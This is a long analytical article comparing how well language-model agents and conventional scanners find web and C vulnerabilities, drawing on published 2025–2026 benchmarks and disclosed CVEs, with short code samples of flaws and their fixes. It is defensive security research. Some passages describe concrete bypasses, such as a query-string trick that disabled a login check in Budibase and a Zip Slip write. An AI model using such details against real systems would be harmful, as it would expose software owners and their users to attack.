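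This evidence comes from only one path traversal flaw. The answer might also have been in the models' training data, since the four flaws became public in September and October 2025 and the researchers couldn't establish the training cut-offs for certain. Neef and colleagues argue against this because no model found the flaw that had been public the longest. That doesn't rule it out, because a model can memorize one report and not another. The test also provides little information about precision, because the models produced more than 1,600 findings, far too many for the researchers to check.

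Results are worse on a larger set of known flaws. In May 2026, Trent Security published a comparison of five tools on 28 CVEs in open-source projects, covering path traversal, cross-site scripting, code injection and OS command injection. According to an unsigned summary by Clawdbytes, Trent ran every tool three times on each CVE and scored two things. "Category detection" required the tool to report the right class of flaw anywhere in the repository. "Detection" also required it to identify the file that the maintainers later fixed.

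| Tool | Right class somewhere | Right class in the repaired file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trent's own agent | 64.3% | 25% |
| Claude Code (Opus 4.7) | 65% | 8.7% |
| Semgrep (rule-based) | about 43% | about 3.6% |
| CodeQL (rule-based) | not given | about 3.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.3) | not given | 1.8% |

The gap between the columns matters because the first column gives a tool credit for reporting path traversal in the wrong file, although a developer who follows the report will find either nothing or a different flaw. The meaning of a claim that a model "detects" 65 per cent of vulnerabilities therefore depends on whether the tester counted such reports.

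But the second column may undercount valid reports. A report can correctly describe a flaw and point to the function that passes on the dangerous input, yet fail the stricter test because the maintainers fixed the flaw in another file. A report can also fail because of the class it gives the flaw. In XWiki, a program for running wikis, Claude Code reported a problem in the vulnerable file but failed the test because it called the problem an XML flaw instead of cross-site scripting.

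Trent designed the comparison, and the winner was its own commercial product. The counts are also small. Trent's 25 per cent corresponds to about seven of the 28 CVEs, and the 3.6 per cent for Semgrep and CodeQL corresponds to one. Three runs on 28 CVEs should give 84 results per tool, but neither 8.7 nor 1.8 per cent is a whole number out of 84, so some runs may be missing from the count. The summary claims a "22x gap" between Trent and Codex, but 25 divided by 1.8 is about 14. The summary also gives no separate result for path traversal, so the tools could have scored better on that class than they did overall.

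Some independent evidence suggests that finding the right file is hard. *Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 500 known flaws. For each flaw, the agent received only a description of its class and had to name the affected files. The best score was 0.229 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall. Only 27 of the 500 tasks concerned path traversal.

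Newer models do better on some tests, but the published totals combine all vulnerability classes. In *We benchmarked 24 SAST tools on ~700 real vulnerabilities*, Hasan scored tools on 26 Python applications and reports a recall of 58 per cent for an agent running GPT-5.5 and 52 per cent for one running Claude Opus 4.8. Hasan's company built the benchmark and entered its own scanner. If the figures are roughly right, a capable agent in 2026 reports about half of the labelled flaws in such applications. The figures don't show whether the missed flaws are mostly subtle or include many unprotected endpoints.

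### Why a missing check can stand out

Peter Stöckli, a researcher at GitHub Security Lab, says in an interview in Help Net Security's *Too many instructions can hold back AI security audits* that language models are especially good at finding inconsistencies. He says authentication and authorization flaws are often inconsistencies, such as when one endpoint lacks an access check that similar endpoints have. This is a plausible reason why models notice missing authentication, even though a missing line of code seems hard to notice.

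GitHub's harness found an example in Outline, an application for shared documents. Users need permission to manage a document's members before they can add a person to it, but they could add a group with only permission to edit the document. Somebody with editing rights could therefore give a group they belonged to administrator rights over the document, and so become an administrator. A reviewer who read only the endpoint for adding groups would see a permission check and might move on, but comparing it with the endpoint for adding people makes it obvious that the check is too weak.

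The comparison supplies the unwritten rule and also gives the model a reason to think the programmers didn't leave the endpoint open on purpose. This matters a lot for missing authentication, because many endpoints are supposed to be public.

Stöckli's explanation fits GitHub's results, but those results don't test it. He used to build identity and access products, and he says this background strongly influenced the first version of the prompts. The team also chose to start with authentication and authorization. A harness designed to look for such flaws will find many of them. A proper test would give models two versions of the same program, one with checks on the neighbouring endpoints and one without, and compare how often the models report the unprotected endpoint.

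The method also can't work unless the model opens both the flawed endpoint and its neighbours. Semgrep's *3.5x more true positives* (2026) claims that models working alone miss up to 90 per cent of endpoints. That figure is a worst case, and Semgrep has a commercial interest in it because it sells a product that directs models to the code they should check.

Models also raise false alarms. An endpoint may look unprotected beside its neighbours because its check is somewhere else. GitHub found that when an application had several layers of authentication, the model sometimes overlooked one and reported a flaw that didn't exist. The `delete_user` function poses the same difficulty.

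Comparison is no help, either, when the check is present everywhere but doesn't work. GitHub's harness nonetheless found a flaw of that kind in Rocket.Chat, a chat application. In outline, the login code was:

```js
const valid = storedHash && validatePassword(password, storedHash);
if (!valid) return false;
```

The programmer had left out `await`, the keyword that makes the program wait for the result of `validatePassword`. Without it, `valid` held a "promise", an object that will hold the result later, instead of true or false. JavaScript treats any object as true, so every password passed the check. In the affected configuration, anyone could log in as any user who had set a password.

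Forgetting `await` is a well-known mistake, and the code is short, but the login function does appear to check the password. To find the flaw, a reader has to look in another file to see what `validatePassword` returns, then work out how JavaScript treats that value. The model did this and explained the flaw correctly, so it was doing more than looking for a missing check.

### What a list of confirmed CVEs contains

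In *Everyone is finding vulns. The hard part is proving them*, Cao and Chaddha credit 22 CVEs in 13 open-source projects to Neo, a product of their company, ProjectDiscovery. Neo combines language models with security tools and an isolated environment where it can run and attack an application. The company says that it didn't tell Neo what to look for, that each search took between half an hour and almost four hours, and that 10 to 20 per cent of the findings were false.

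The table sorts the 22 by the short descriptions in the company's list. Some could go in more than one row.

| Type of flaw | CVEs | Where |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missing authentication | 3 | Glances (2), Checkmate |
| Path traversal | 1 | changedetection.io |
| Other failures of authentication | 2 | Budibase, ClaudecodeUI |
| Other ways to read files on the server | 2 | Crawl4AI, changedetection.io |
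| Cross-site scripting | 5 | NocoDB (2), changedetection.io (2), beautiful-mermaid |
| Server-side request forgery | 3 | Gitea, SiYuan, Faraday |
| SQL, command or code injection | 3 | Glances, ClaudecodeUI, Crawl4AI |
| Other, including one IDOR | 3 | Checkmate, Chamilo, AVideo |

Four of the 22 vulnerabilities are path traversal or missing authentication, narrowly defined. The count rises to eight if it includes every authentication failure and every way of reading the server's files. Most of the list still belongs to other classes, which counts against the idea that model-driven tools find only path traversal and missing logins. The other 14 aren't necessarily subtle, since cross-site scripting can also be simple, such as printing a visitor's text on a page without cleaning it.

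Cao and Chaddha explain five of the flaws in detail, and for these the class name is a poor guide to how hard the flaw is to find. Budibase, a tool for building internal business applications, lets other services call certain addresses without logging in. It recognised those addresses by searching the whole requested web address, including the part after the question mark, for text such as `webhooks/trigger`. A visitor can put anything after the question mark, so adding `?/webhooks/trigger` to any request switched off the login check. The server refused a request for the list of users, then returned the full list when Neo added that text.

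The flaw is simple in that all the relevant code fits in a few lines, but finding it requires knowledge of what the web framework includes in its `url` value. Neo could also test for the flaw by sending two requests and comparing the replies. A model that only reads code must rely on what it knows about the framework, and if that knowledge is uncertain, it can only report a guess.

The path traversal case is in changedetection.io, which monitors websites for changes. It restores backups from ZIP archives, and the endpoint that accepted them required no login. According to the write-up, the program unpacked the archive with Python's `extractall` without checking the file names inside, so an attacker could overwrite part of the program's own code. This is the "Zip Slip" pattern from the OpenClaw reports. The explanation seems incomplete, though, because `extractall` normally removes `..` from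 the names in a ZIP archive. Cao and Chaddha say that Neo confirmed a write outside the extraction folder, so the cause may involve code that they don't show.

The list is good evidence that a model with the right tools can find authentication flaws in popular, actively maintained software, but much weaker evidence of how reliably it does so. ProjectDiscovery doesn't say how many projects Neo searched without finding anything, or how many flaws remained in the 13 where it found something. The 22 flaws it found could therefore be most of those present in the projects it searched, or a small fraction.

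### What happens when the model looks again

In 2025 the agents gave inconsistent results when the same search was repeated. Semgrep ran Claude Code's IDOR search three times on each of three of its applications, with the same prompt and code. For one application the runs produced 3, 6 and 11 findings, which only partly overlapped. In another, only the first run reported a search function that lacked an authorization check.

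Semgrep's explanation is that a large program doesn't fit in the model's working context, so the agent has to summarise what it has read and loses details such as function names and file paths. That may be right, but Semgrep didn't test it. The partly random way models choose their words is a simpler cause that probably contributes too, because two runs can open different files early on and then search different parts of the program.

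After more than 500 hours of testing, the security vendor Tenable reports in *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview* that one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 also gave different outputs for identical inputs. GitHub recommends running its harness more than once, perhaps with different models, because a second run sometimes produces entirely different results.

The WordPress test gives a rough measure of how consistent a model is between runs. For each of 20 combinations of plugin and prompt, Neef and colleagues checked whether a model's three runs agreed on the known flaw. They agreed in 95 per cent of combinations for Gemini, 75 per cent for Claude and 50 per cent for each of Alibaba's two open-weight Qwen models. These figures are inflated because no model ever found the cross-site scripting flaw in one of the plugins, so five of the 20 combinations count as perfect agreement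 for every model. Without those five, agreement falls to 14 of 15 for Gemini, 10 of 15 for Claude and 5 of 15 for each Qwen model.

Gemini was the most consistent model and found the known flaw in 48 per cent of its attempts. Claude was less consistent but found it in 63 per cent. Gemini mostly missed the same flaws each time.

This difference determines whether repeating the search is worth the money for somebody checking their own software. If a model has a 60 per cent chance of finding a certain unprotected endpoint in each run, and the runs are independent, three runs have about a 94 per cent chance of finding it at least once. Repeating the search was affordable at 2025 prices, since Claude Code's searches for six classes in Semgrep's eleven applications cost $114 in total. Somebody still has to check the additional false reports, which usually costs more than running the model.

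In the WordPress test, prompts that named the vulnerability class generally did better than open-ended ones, while long, detailed instructions made little difference. Semgrep saw something similar with Claude Code's general security review command. On three applications, the command found a single cross-site scripting flaw and often missed problems that Claude Code had reported when asked about one class at a time. The comparison is a little unfair because Anthropic designed the command for reviewing recent changes, not whole programs. Still, searching for path traversal and then separately for missing authentication is probably a better use of two runs than asking for "all vulnerabilities" twice.

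Repetition fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. Across 90 attempts, six models with five prompts and three runs each, nobody got a correct report of the cross-site scripting flaw in the WordPress plugin. The code first made the visitor's text safe and then altered it in a way that made it dangerous again. When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that the models that reached this code saw the cleaning step and concluded that an attack was impossible. (The flaw also required a setting that is off by default, which may have led some models to ignore it.)

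Path traversal filters that almost work pose the same difficulty, so the models' success with FormGent may be weak evidence of how well they would do on such filters.

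## What happens when an access rule is spread across a program?

In the WordPress test, the models that reached a cleaning step treated it as proof that the plugin was safe. An access check can mislead a reader in the same way, because it may run on every request and still protect the wrong object. To notice the mistake, a reader has to follow an identifier from the web address to the database, often through several files.

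### A check on one object, a deletion of another

Suppose an application keeps files in projects, and only the members of a project may delete its files.

```python
# routes.py
@app.delete("/projects/<int:project_id>/files/<int:file_id>")
@login_required                 # turns away anyone not logged in
def delete_file(project_id, file_id):
    if not is_member(current_user, project_id):
        abort(403)
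    files.delete(file_id)
    return "deleted"

# files.py
def delete(file_id):
    file = db.find(File, id=file_id)
    if file is None:
        abort(404)
    db.remove(file)
```

Alice is a member of project 7. File 912 is in project 8, which she can't open. She asks the server to delete `/projects/7/files/912`. The program checks that she has logged in and that she belongs to project 7. Both are true, so it deletes file 912.

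The program is safe only if file 912 is in project 7, but neither `routes.py` nor `files.py` checks this. Every line still looks correct to someone reviewing either one alone. `routes.py` has a login check and a membership check, and the address suggests that the file is inside the project. `files.py` has a function that deletes the file it receives, which is reasonable because a nightly clean-up job might call the same function with no user involved.

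The repair makes the database search depend on both identifiers:

```python
# routes.py
    files.delete(project_id, file_id)

# files.py
def delete(project_id, file_id):
    file = db.find(File, id=file_id, project_id=project_id)
    if file is None:
        abort(404)
    db.remove(file)
```

Project 7 has no file 912, so Alice now gets a "not found" error.

When a user's access to an object depends on its parent, such as the organization an invoice belongs to, the program must check both that the user belongs to the parent and that the parent owns the object. Semgrep's *Can LLMs Detect IDORs?* (2025) gives an example in which the programmer checks that an invoice belongs to an organization but forgets to check that the user does. An attacker then only has to send an invoice number with the matching organization number.

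Semgrep (2026) found this pattern repeatedly when it compared its own product with scanners from Anthropic and OpenAI. Semgrep also explains why conventional tools struggle with the pattern. Data-flow tracking can follow `file_id` from the address to the deletion, but it can't determine whether the check along the way was for the same object. A rule that requires a membership check before every deletion would not flag the flawed code.

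### Where the 2025 reports went wrong

In November 2025, Semgrep sorted the IDOR reports from its earlier test of coding agents by where each application kept its access check. It also added a run of Codex with a newer model, GPT-5-Codex. The table shows how many of the reports were real.

| Where the access check is | Claude Code (Sonnet 4) | Codex (GPT-5-Codex) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nowhere | 11 of 16 | 0 of 5 |
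| In one function or file | 3 of 6 | 1 of 25 |
| Spread over several files | 0 of 19 | 1 of 10 |
| In a framework that applies it automatically | 0 of 18 | 0 of 4 |

The Claude Code column adds up to 14 real findings, but Semgrep's text gives 13. Both give a total of 59 reports, so somebody probably counted one report as real in the table and false in the text. The difference is too small to affect the pattern.

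Most of the errors were false alarms about endpoints whose access checks were elsewhere in the program. In a typical case, the model judged only the endpoint, which took a project number from the request, called a function named `fetch_project_handler` and returned the result without restricting who could request it. But the handler, in another part of the program, called `project.user_has_access(current_user)`, and the definition of a project allowed access only to its owner.

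Frameworks hide the check even better. Semgrep shows a page for administrators that begins like this:

```python
class AdminDashboard(AdminAccessControl):
    def get(self, project_id):
        ...
```

The class `AdminAccessControl` adds a login check and an administrator check to every function of every class built on it. In the dashboard's file, the only sign of these checks is the class's name in brackets. In Django, another Python framework, programmers can put the checks in a separate file that lists the site's addresses, so the code for a page may not show them at all.

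These figures again measure precision, so "0 of 19" means that none of the 19 reports was correct, not that 19 flaws were missed. If every cross-file check in the eleven applications worked, a perfect tool would have reported nothing in that row.

The difficulty is different in the top row, where the program has no check and the model only has to decide whether the programmers left it out on purpose. One application had a function called `validate_project_access` that contained only a comment that it would be written in the next version, and the model correctly reported the missing check. Elsewhere the models reported pages that anyone is supposed to see, such as public profiles. Semgrep had also prompted the agents to fix what they found, and adding a check to a public profile could break the site.

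Semgrep concludes that the agents were most accurate when the access logic was in one place. That describes Claude Code well, but not GPT-5-Codex, which was wrong in 24 of 25 reports about code with all its protection in one function or file. One of its two real findings involved a check spread over several files, but two findings are too few to establish a trend in either direction.

One application seems to account for ten of Claude Code's real IDOR findings. At most three of those ten can belong to the row for a single function or file, so at least seven of the 11 in the top row of Claude Code's column would come from that application.

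### A real flaw in one function

Claude Code's best documented success in this study is CVE-2025-59034, a flaw in Indico, a program for managing events. In outline, the code was:

```python
def export_user(user, requested_id):   # user is the caller
    if user is None:
        refuse("log in first")
    user = find_user(requested_id)     # user is now the requested profile
    if user is None:
        refuse("no such profile")
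    if not user.can_be_modified(user):
        refuse("access denied")
    return details_of(user)
```

The programmer used the name `user` for both the caller and the owner of the requested profile. By the time the program reaches the permission check, `user` means the owner, so the program checks whether the owner may modify their own profile. That check always passes, so any logged-in user could read anyone's details. Naming the requested profile `target` and calling `target.can_be_modified(user)` would fix the bug.

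This is close to the mistake in `delete_file`, because a check runs but compares the wrong things. The model still found it, which suggests that a 2025 model can catch a misdirected check when all the evidence is within a dozen lines. This is only one case, though, and the flaw was fairly mild. OSV's *CVE-2025-59034* (2025), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, rates its severity 4.3 out of 10 and places it in an old interface for retrieving user details. NVD's *CVE-2025-59034* (2025), the US government's record, lists it under CWE-639, the class for IDOR.

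Semgrep notes that a rule-based tool could also find this flaw, but usually only after someone has written a rule for the application's own permission functions.

### Mythos and Codex Security in August 2026

Semgrep's 2026 comparison is the best published attempt to measure how many IDOR flaws such tools miss. It covered three products:

- Claude Security, Anthropic's own harness for scanning code, running Mythos, the model that Tenable had found inconsistent.
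- Codex Security, OpenAI's equivalent.
- Semgrep Multimodal, which uses rules to trace where each value from a request goes and then asks a model whether the access check on that route covers the object.

Semgrep ran Multimodal and Mythos on the same versions of four repositories and scored both products against 275 hand-reviewed labels. According to Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026), 144 of the labels mark real flaws and the rest mark code that a tool should not flag.

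| Product | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Semgrep Multimodal | 57.5% | 59.9% |
| Claude Security with Mythos | 80.1% | 13.9% |
| Codex Security | about 41% (calculated) | 11.3% |

(Semgrep gives no precision for Codex Security in its text. The figure here follows from its recall and its F1 score of 17.7 per cent, F1 being the harmonic mean of precision and recall.)

Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws. Its precision was 80 per cent, so it made about 25 reports, of which five were wrong. A developer could check them all in a day or two, but 124 flaws would remain unreported. More than four in ten of Multimodal's reports were false, so its user has far more to read and discard, but also learns about many more real flaws.

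Across three runs, Multimodal reported 63 real flaws that Mythos had missed, and it found 40 of them every time. Semgrep describes three recurring patterns but doesn't say how many flaws belong to each:

- The program requires a login and then returns whatever record the caller's identifier selects. Sometimes it passes the caller's username along for the audit log without ever using it to limit the database query. Some codebases even have a safe function that takes the user into account and an unsafe one that takes only the identifier, and the endpoint calls the unsafe one.
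- The program checks access to a parent and then changes a child, as `delete_file` does.
- The program lets a user advance a business process without checking that the process is theirs. A request to `/startProcess/{id}` may confirm that the process exists and is ready to start, but not that the caller owns it or has it as an assigned task. The attacker can then start, approve or cancel other people's work.

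Only the parent-and-child pattern always includes an access check on the wrong object. In the other two patterns, the program may never check ownership. Semgrep calls these flaws hard because the surrounding code looks orderly: it requires a login and returns sensible errors for missing records. But a missing ownership check resembles the kind of flaw in the top row of the 2025 table, where Claude Code's reports were most often right. Even so, a tool can be right every time it reports a certain kind of flaw and still miss most instances of it.

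### How fair the comparison was

Semgrep sells the product that won and has used this class of flaw to market it from the beginning. *Catching IDORs, Broken Authorization, and Other Logic Issues with Semgrep AI-Powered Detection* (Moxon, 2025) announced a trial version eight days after Semgrep published its analysis of what Claude Code and Codex got wrong. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to have replied to the August comparison.

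Semgrep's own researchers made the labels, but it's less clear how they first found the flaws. Semgrep's *Evaluating GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra, and Sol* (2026) says that researchers judged the real findings on these benchmarks "over ten runs". That could mean they reviewed the output of scanning tools, possibly including their own. If Multimodal supplied many of the candidates, the list would lack flaws that it can't find, and Multimodal's measured recall would be too high.

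Some evidence counts against the worst version of this suspicion, that the list of flaws is simply a record of what Semgrep's current product, Multimodal, reports. Semgrep's *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026) examined the hardest of the four repositories, which had 27 labelled flaws. Five models scanned it five times each, and all of them missed the same 19. Multimodal found only two of those 19, so the other 17 must have come from somewhere else, such as manual review, another tool or a different version of Multimodal.

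Semgrep had another advantage that doesn't depend on the labels. It says it built the benchmark to learn where its own harness performs poorly, and it has used the same four repositories for months. Improving a tool this way tends to fit it to the test. Anthropic and OpenAI had no comparable chance to practise on these labels. A fair test would need repositories that Semgrep's engineers had not used during development.

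The products also differed in scope. Claude Security searched for many classes of vulnerability, whereas Semgrep's *AI-powered detection overview* describes its product as aimed at gaps in authorization. Models generally did better in the WordPress test when the prompt named the class, so Mythos might well have found more IDOR flaws if its prompt had named only those. The comparison is still useful to a company that plans to run one general scan and wants to know what it will miss.

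The result also does not isolate Mythos's contribution, because Semgrep could run the model only inside Claude Security. A harness can have a very large effect. In Semgrep's *Kimi K3's Code Security Results Look Competitive* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, found 25 per cent of the labelled flaws with a prompt and basic tools, and 73 per cent inside the Multimodal harness, but its precision fell from 88 to 53 per cent. Part of the gain in recall probably comes from flaws in endpoints that a model never examines on its own.

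### Figures that do not fit together

Some of the published numbers conflict if every product was tested on the same 144 flaws. A recall of 59.9 per cent would mean that Multimodal found about 86 flaws per run. Mythos found 20 in total, so it must have missed at least 66 of those 86, but Semgrep gives that number as 63.

One possible explanation is that Semgrep scored Mythos against a longer list of flaws than it used for the other models. Semgrep reports that GLM 5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, had a recall of 16 per cent and cost $4.29 per run, or $0.23 per real flaw. Dividing the two costs gives about 19 flaws, which is 16 per cent of 119 but 13 per cent of 144. The same calculation gives about 28 flaws for Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 17 for Opus 4.8, and their published recall also fits a total of 119.

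This affects some of Semgrep's headline claims. Semgrep says GLM 5.2 found more of the flaws than Mythos, but by count GLM 5.2 would have found 19 and Mythos 20. Mythos would also rank higher by recall than 15th of 17 configurations, where Semgrep places it. Opus 4.7 would still be ahead of Mythos. Multimodal would be too, because Mythos missed 40 flaws that Multimodal found in every run, twice as many as Mythos found in total.

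The scoring methods differed too. Semgrep used another language model, supplemented by fixed rules, to check whether Mythos's reports matched the labels, but used only fixed rules for the other models. Semgrep says the scoring method changed its results enough that it is rerunning the test.

Results for the same models have also changed a lot from one Semgrep post to the next. The table shows recall with the same kind of guided prompt, which explains what an IDOR is and suggests how to search for one. The August 14 column comes from Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026).

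| Model | June 12 | July 22 | August 14 | August 25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | – | 58.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 19.0% | 34.5% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12.6% | 21.0% | 14.3% | 14.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | – | 23.8% | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | – | – | 13.9% | 11.7% |

Variation between runs could explain some of this, as could changes to the labels or the scoring. Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (June 2026) warned that its results came from "one task, one dataset, one run". Differences of a few percentage points between models in these posts probably mean very little.

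The most important discrepancy is between Semgrep's two recall figures for Opus 5. On August 14, Semgrep reported 58.8 per cent recall and 74.1 per cent precision for Opus 5 with only the guided prompt. Semgrep's own product later scored 59.9 per cent recall and 57.5 per cent precision. If the earlier figures are right, a new model with a good prompt had nearly matched the product's recall and raised fewer false alarms. Eleven days after the August 14 report, Semgrep lowered Opus 5's recall to 38.2 per cent without explaining why. Even that is nearly three times Mythos's 13.9 per cent, so the Mythos result is a poor guide to what the best models could do by then.

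### What the missed flaws had in common

Semgrep also examined the code behind the 19 flaws that all five models missed. In about half, the information needed to see the flaw was spread across the code that the request passes through. Some of the missing checks concerned who owned a whole collection of records, and some of the dangerous operations were one step removed from any web address. These misses fit the idea that models struggle when an access rule involves several parts of a program.

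The models also missed IDORs that didn't involve a rule spread across the program. They found every IDOR in the code that downloads files but missed the same short mistake in the code for documents, prompts and tools. Semgrep's explanation is that tutorials use file downloads as the standard example, so the models have learned the example better than the principle. That's possible, but we can't tell from the locations of the missed flaws whether a model read the document code and judged it safe, or reported the file downloads and never opened the rest.

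Running more models hardly helped. The best model found 7 of the 27 flaws over its five scans, and all five models together found 8. Semgrep chose this repository because it was the hardest of the four and says recall was higher on the others, so the 70 per cent of flaws that every model missed isn't typical.

### Results from other testers

GitHub Security Lab's results look much more favourable, and several of its examples resemble what Mythos missed. In WooCommerce, software for running online shops, GitHub's harness found that any logged-in customer could read the orders of guests, people who had bought without an account, including their names, addresses and phone numbers. In Spree, another shop program, a visitor who hadn't logged in could collect guests' addresses by counting upwards through the identifiers. The team then found similar flaws in two more shop programs. GitHub says all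 of these had gone unnoticed for years.

The harness also found flaws that span multiple files. Comparing sibling endpoints may have helped it find the flaw in Outline, but it also had to connect the endpoint for adding a group to permission rules in separate files.

In another case, the model found that someone with read-only access to a document could make an editable copy of it. It classified this as harmless because the same person could have copied and pasted the text. That judgement depends on what the access rule is for, and the agents in the 2025 test often got such judgements wrong when they reported public data as exposed.

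None of this contradicts a low recall, because GitHub had no list of the flaws that its harness missed.

An independent recall figure for authorization flaws would be stronger evidence, but the closest alternative comes from Endor Labs, another seller and a competitor of Semgrep. Endor Labs pooled the confirmed findings of every tool in its test, added flaws from manual review and counted each tool's misses against that list. It is more open than Semgrep about where the flaws came from. Its own product did best in the test, finding 2.6 times as many real vulnerabilities as Claude.

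### False alarms and missed flaws

Semgrep's two studies recorded opposite failures, so they don't support a single finding that models can't follow access rules across files. In 2025, Claude Code made 59 reports, about three quarters of them wrong. In 2026, Claude Security with Mythos made about 25 reports, most of them right, but missed 124 known flaws, for a recall of 13.9 per cent. The 2025 study gives no recall figure, so it is unknown whether the newer product found a larger or smaller share of the flaws.

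Reading too little of a program could cause both errors. When a model examines only an endpoint and the check is in another file, it reports safe code as flawed. When the endpoint contains a check and the model doesn't follow the identifiers into the next file, it treats flawed code as safe, as a hurried reviewer of `delete_file` would. Which error is more common would then depend on how the application arranges its checks and how much evidence the tool requires before reporting a flaw.

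The instructions probably pushed the results in the same directions. The 2025 prompt implied that there were flaws to find, which encourages weak reports. Mythos ran inside a product that searched for many classes of vulnerability and returned a short, selective list. Mythos may have found some of the 124 flaws but left them out for lack of proof. The applications also differed, so the rise in precision from 22 to 80 per cent can't be credited to the newer model alone.

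For any given flaw that a model missed, Semgrep's results don't show whether the model read the endpoint, the access check and the database query but misjudged them, or left at least one of them unread.

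## Can models tell flawed code from safe code when shown the right place?

To find out whether a model misjudged code or never read it, researchers can put the code in the prompt and ask whether it is vulnerable. They usually know the answer because the project's maintainers later fixed the code. A wrong answer can mean that the model judged badly, that the code was labeled incorrectly, or that the excerpt doesn't contain enough information to decide.

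### A test without safe code

*LLMs Can Now Find Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, an undated post by Vidoc Security, a company that sells code scanning, reports a success rate of 80 per cent. The post describes o3 as OpenAI's latest model, so the test probably dates from around mid-2025. The company collected 95 flaws that people had found in open-source software by matching CVEs with the changes that fixed them. They include 15 cases of cross-site scripting, 14 of cross-site request forgery (a hostile website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in) and nine of improper access control.

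The company kept only flaws that a person could identify by reading a single file, which excludes flaws spread over two files, such as the one in `delete_file`. The post calls 80 per cent "a floor, not a ceiling", but for vulnerabilities in general it seems more likely to be a ceiling, because the selection removed many of the hardest cases.

Vidoc Security doesn't explain what the models saw, what counted as identifying a flaw, or which model reached 80 per cent. The score would be much less impressive if a model could make ten guesses about a file and get credit for one being correct. All 95 cases also contained vulnerable code, so a program that always answered "vulnerable" would score 100 per cent on a yes-or-no version of the test.

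The company gives rough figures for false alarms. It says models produce about three wrong ideas for each real flaw, and lists Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 at "1 out of 3" and Anthropic's Sonnet 4 at "1 out of 289". If these figures mean one real flaw in every 3 or 289 reports, a developer using Sonnet 4 would have to read almost a hundred times as many reports to find each one as a developer using Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3.

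According to the post, the leading rule-based scanners found at most a quarter as many of the 95 flaws as the models did. But the company points out that the projects had probably used such scanners already. Their developers would have fixed the flaws that the scanners could find, which would make the test set unusually hard for those tools.

### Frontier models on 150 labelled functions

*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues, May 2026) reports results on 150 functions in C, Java and Python, of which 78 were flawed and 72 safe. Each model had to decide whether a function was vulnerable and name the CWE class. A flawed function counted as found only if the class matched exactly.

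| Model | Flawed functions found (of 78) | Safe functions flagged (of 72) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SuperIntel Defense-LLM | 66 (85%) | 7 (10%) |
| Codex 5.3 | 64 (82%) | 11 (15%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70 (90%) | 20 (28%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 71 (91%) | 26 (36%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72 (92%) | 31 (43%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70 (90%) | 33 (46%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 58 (74%) | 24 (33%) |

The authors built the model in the first row, and their paper argues that security needs specialised models like it. The model found two more flaws than Codex and raised four fewer false alarms, but this difference is too small to settle whether the paper is right. The authors also trained it partly on material built from published CVEs, which may overlap with the test functions. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 ran without its reasoning mode. The authors tried to include Mythos and Claude Opus 4.8, but their requests were refused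 as a possible cybersecurity risk, so the results don't cover the strongest models of the time.

Opus 4.7 missed only seven of the 78 flawed functions, and some of the misses in this test may be disagreements about labels. All the models had trouble distinguishing missing authorization (CWE-862) from incorrect authorization (CWE-863), and a model that identified a missing check but chose the other class got no credit.

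False alarms were a bigger problem than missed flaws for most models. On C code, four of the six general-purpose models found at least 95 per cent of the flaws, but no more than 58 per cent of their reports were real. Dahiya and colleagues suggest that the models treat ordinary C operations, such as managing memory by hand, as dangerous whether or not the code is wrong.

### What happens when flaws are rare

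About half of the functions in this test were flawed. In a real program the share is far lower, and precision depends heavily on it:

```
precision = h × p / (h × p + f × (1 − p))
```

Here *h* is the share of flawed functions the model flags, *f* is the share of safe functions it flags, and *p* is the share of all functions that are flawed. For Opus 4.7, *h* is 71/78, or 91 per cent, and *f* is 26/72, or 36 per cent. In the test, *p* was 52 per cent, so precision was 73 per cent.

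Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and 10 of them are flawed. At the same rates, Opus 4.7 would flag about 9 of the 10 flawed functions and 357 of the 990 safe ones. Its precision would be 9/366, or about 2.5 per cent, and a developer would read roughly 40 reports for each real flaw. SuperIntel's model would flag about 8 flawed functions and 96 safe ones, so its precision would still fall from 90 to 8 per cent. For half of Opus 4.7's reports to be real, it would have to flag fewer than 1 per cent of safe functions.

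This calculation assumes that someone asks about every function once and believes every answer. It also assumes that the model would flag ordinary functions as often as it flagged the safe functions in the test. That is probably too pessimistic, because many functions in a real program do nothing that could look dangerous.

A second check helps a lot. If it rejected 90 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real findings, about 8 real findings and 36 false alarms would remain, raising precision to 19 per cent. GitHub's harness, which rechecks each suggestion in a fresh context, did much better. But a second model can't remove a mistake it also makes, and Dahiya and colleagues found some safe functions that every model flagged.

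### Pairs of flawed and repaired functions

A test also depends on which safe functions it contains. Consider this C function, which copies a name into a space of 64 characters:

```c
int set_name(const char *input, size_t len) {
    char name[64];
    if (len > 64) return -1;
    memcpy(name, input, len);
    name[len] = '\0';
    return save(name);
}
```

The positions in `name` run from 0 to 63. If `len` is 64, the function writes the terminating zero to position 64, one place past the end. Changing `len > 64` to `len >= 64` fixes the bug.

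A model that has learned only that copying memory into a fixed-size buffer is often dangerous will flag this function and pass an unrelated one that formats a date, getting both right without understanding either. Given the flawed function and its repaired version, the same model will flag both and get the repaired one wrong. To get both right, it has to detect the changed comparison and work out what happens when `len` is 64. A model that always misses the repair gives both versions the same answer and is right half of the time.

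PrimeVul, a collection published in 2024, helped to establish this kind of test. According to Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?*, the models in the PrimeVul test consistently failed to distinguish flawed code from its repaired version. Those models are now several generations old.

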